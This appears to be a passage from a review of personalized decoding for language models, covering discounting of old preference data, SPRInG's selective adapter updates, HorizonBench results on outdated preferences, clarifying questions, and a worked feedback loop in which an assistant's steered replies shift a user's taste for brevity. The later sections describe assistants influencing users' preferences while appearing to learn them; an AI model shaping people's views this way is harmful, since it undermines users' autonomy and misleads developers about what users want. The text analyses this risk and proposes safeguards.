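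In some of these experiments, Son and colleagues applied a discount factor of 0.95 per time step rather than per comparison. The 10,000 comparisons were spread over 100 steps, so a memory of 20 steps contained about 2,000 comparisons, enough to keep random error small. One user making a few comparisons a week provides far less data. The experiments also fine-tuned a single model on pooled preferences, so discounting within one person's decoding profile remains mostly a proposal.

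Their theory separates the error from learning with limited data from the error from tracking a moving target, which is the trade-off in the table. The best factor in their proof depends on the total amount of drift, which a developer won't know in advance.

Discounting also works well with shrinkage. If a user stops making comparisons for six months and the discount factor is applied daily, their old choices will count for almost nothing. Shrinkage then moves the profile back toward the population average until there is enough new evidence, so the estimate doesn't rest on whatever the user chose on their first day back.

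### Updating only on surprising examples

SPRInG tries to separate lasting changes from one-off behavior by choosing which new examples to learn from. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on that person's writing. When new writing arrives, they score each example by

$$S = \big(\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{adapted}}\big) + \log p_{\text{base}}$$

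Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability the original model assigns to the text, averaged over its tokens, and $p_{\text{adapted}}$ is the same for the model with the user's current adapter. The difference in parentheses is large when the adapter makes the text less likely, which suggests that the user has started doing something new. The last term keeps out garbled text, which every model assigns a low probability. SPRInG updates the adapter on the 30% of examples with the highest scores.

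Kim and Kim first checked whether people's writing changes over time. They divided the abstracts of 100 researchers and the Amazon reviews of 100 customers into five consecutive periods. Differences between the first and last periods were 1.86 to 7.13 times as large as differences between random parts of the same person's writing. Kim and Kim acknowledge that not every change reflects a preference. For example, a researcher may move to a new topic, or a customer who used to review headphones may buy a stroller.

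Selective updating helped with abstracts. Word overlap with what the researcher wrote next was 0.324 after updating on the selected 30% of the data, 0.312 with a random 30%, and 0.300 with all the data. For reviews, the selected examples barely beat random ones (0.313 to 0.312). Using less data may explain part of the gain, because a random 30% also beat all the data on both tasks. But the choice of examples matters for abstracts, where updating on the lowest-scoring 30% gave an overlap of only 0.284.

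One surprising choice can't show whether a user's preference has changed or the choice was just an exception, so a decoder could wait for several. Suppose a user's weight on brevity is either still +1 or has switched to −1, and the responses differ by one point in brevity. Each choice of the longer response favors the switch by 2.7 to one, so five in a row favor it by nearly 150 to one. As with context shifts, a search through a long history will turn up some such runs by chance, and a series of requests on one topic could also produce one. Waiting for repeated evidence is a standard statistical idea, but its value for personalized decoding is untested.

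### Why assistants should sometimes ask

Each of HorizonBench's 4,245 questions comes with about six months of conversation with a simulated user and five possible replies. The users never say outright that a preference has changed. In one example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

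All 25 models that Li and colleagues tested chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. It made up 29.2% of their errors on average, compared with an expected 25%. All the models were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Both gaps are small. Most mistakes had some other cause, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the history.

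In tests of five models on changed preferences, replacing the full history with ten turns lowered every model's accuracy, whether the turns were chosen by keyword, by similarity of meaning or by date. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the five, fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. A conversation about a promotion doesn't mention Socratic discussion, so a search for the user's taste in discussion won't find it. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event on 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random found it on 22.1%.

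In a further test with 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Even with the right passages, the models often failed to infer a change that the user hadn't stated.

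Training models to make better inferences from life events may help less with real people than on the benchmark, because real people are less predictable. A language model wrote both the events and the new preferences, so every change in the benchmark is one that a model would readily predict from its event. In the 13-week survey behind the benchmark, only 17.5% of events changed a group of related preferences by the researchers' standard. An assistant that updated its profile of a user after every promotion or move would usually record a change that hadn't happened. It would do better to ask the user whether their preferences had changed.

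Results with other simulated users support the same conclusion. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed preferences less well when users expressed them indirectly and when the history was longer. A user's direct answer to a recent question avoids both problems.

Models can learn to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a complete user profile, generates questions about it, and removes the answers one at a time. It then trains a model to reverse the process by asking for what is missing, and reports that the model becomes much better at drawing out preferences. For an experiment with people, *Is That Clear?* (2026) looked for questions about preferences that the user had left open and that could change the recommendation.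 The same rule makes sense for a style profile, since asking about formality doesn't help if both candidate drafts are equally formal.

The wording of a question can affect the answer, so it is safer to show the user a short draft and a longer one and ask which they would send than to ask "Should I keep it short?" The developer can also add the user's choice to the profile as a comparison. Like retraining, asking the user helps more with drift than with influence.

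### A profile that fits while the user changes

A simple loop shows why accurate measurement doesn't reveal influence. Put brevity on a scale where 0 is the base model's usual style and 1 is fully brief. A user's taste for brevity starts at 0.6, and because this is above zero, the assistant always writes fully brief replies. After each one, the user's taste moves a tenth of the way toward what they have just read:

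$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.1\,(1 - w_t), \qquad w_t = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.9^t$$

After ten rounds, the user's taste for brevity is 0.86. If the developer measures it perfectly every time, the profile fits well throughout, even though almost a third of the user's current taste comes from the assistant.

The developer's usual statistics would even improve. If the taste is a preference weight and two responses differ by one point, the best possible accuracy at predicting the user's choices rises from 65% to 70%. The developer would probably conclude that the assistant was learning the user's preferences.

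Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people don't come to like warmth just because they are used to it, so the loop won't apply to every attribute. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) concerns a similar loop, in which language models learn from people's preferences while also influencing them, which could entrench views across whole groups. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that personalization makes a model both more persuasive and easier for the user to sway, so that the user and model reinforce each other's views.

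The table shows what happens to the same user under different limits.

| Replies the user reads | Taste after ten rounds | Where taste settles |
|---|---|---|
| All fully brief | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| One in five unsteered, on average | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| All with brevity of 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| All unsteered | 0.21 | 0 |

### What safeguards could achieve

Occasional unsteered replies would slow the loop and show the user styles that the assistant would otherwise stop offering. The assistant could, for example, show an unsteered reply next to a steered one and ask which is better. This comparison can't reveal influence by itself, because after ten rounds the user would choose the brief reply 70% of the time, which would seem to confirm the profile.

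To measure influence, a developer would need to randomly assign some users to receive unsteered replies for the whole period, then compare the groups. In this example, users with unsteered replies would choose a brief response 55% of the time, and the others 70%. With about 80 people in each group making one choice each, the gap would be twice its standard error. A company with many users could easily run this experiment, but it would measure only the effect of steering, not of the assistant as a whole, because the unsteered group's preference has also changed, from 0.6 to 0.21.

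These experiments would be more useful if the developer recorded, for every comparison, the style of the replies the user had recently read and how strongly the decoder had steered them. Choices made after a long run of brief replies could then count for less as evidence of what the user wanted before reading them. But these records alone can't show whether brief replies led a user to prefer brevity, because users who already like brevity also receive more brief replies. To find out, the developer needs to vary some replies at random, for example by occasionally leaving one unsteered, and record when this happens.

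Profiles that users can edit are easier to provide. Kim and Kim recommend letting people reset or change their preferences, partly because personalization can create echo chambers. Puech and colleagues propose letting students see and change the teaching style they receive, and measuring how much they learn, since students may not learn best from the style they like. Neither paper tests these recommendations.

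Editing the profile should work well against mistakes and ordinary drift. If the profile lists "concise" and the user no longer wants that, one click replaces many comparisons. Editing is less useful against influence, because the user in the loop would agree with a brevity setting of 0.86. Showing that the setting was 0.6 ten rounds ago would help them decide whether they welcome the change. Even this has a risk, since people who accept a false account of their choices may later act on it.

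People also need to understand a profile to edit it. The 41 named attributes of the method Drift would work reasonably well on a settings page. T-POP's neural network has no named settings, so users could reset it or choose between versions, but couldn't adjust a single trait such as warmth.

There is more evidence for limits on steering strength, although researchers have tested them for other reasons. In T-POP, a strength of 1 produced the best text, while strengths of 2 and 5 made it worse. *CoSteer* (2026) uses a small model on the user's device to steer a larger one in the cloud. It penalizes departures from the unsteered model to prevent overly aggressive steering and preserve the larger model's abilities. CoSteer also keeps the user's personal information on the device, which protects privacy but does not reduce how much steering can influence the user.

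A penalty on each reply may not limit the assistant's total influence on the user, because it starts afresh with every prompt and many small pushes can add up. In the loop, holding brevity at 0.7 does limit the total effect, because it fixes where the user's taste settles. If the developer raised the limit whenever the user's measured taste rose, the taste could keep climbing. A fixed limit avoids this, but it also holds back a user who has come to want shorter replies for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a new job. The developer could let such users change the limit themselves, while keeping automatic updates within it.
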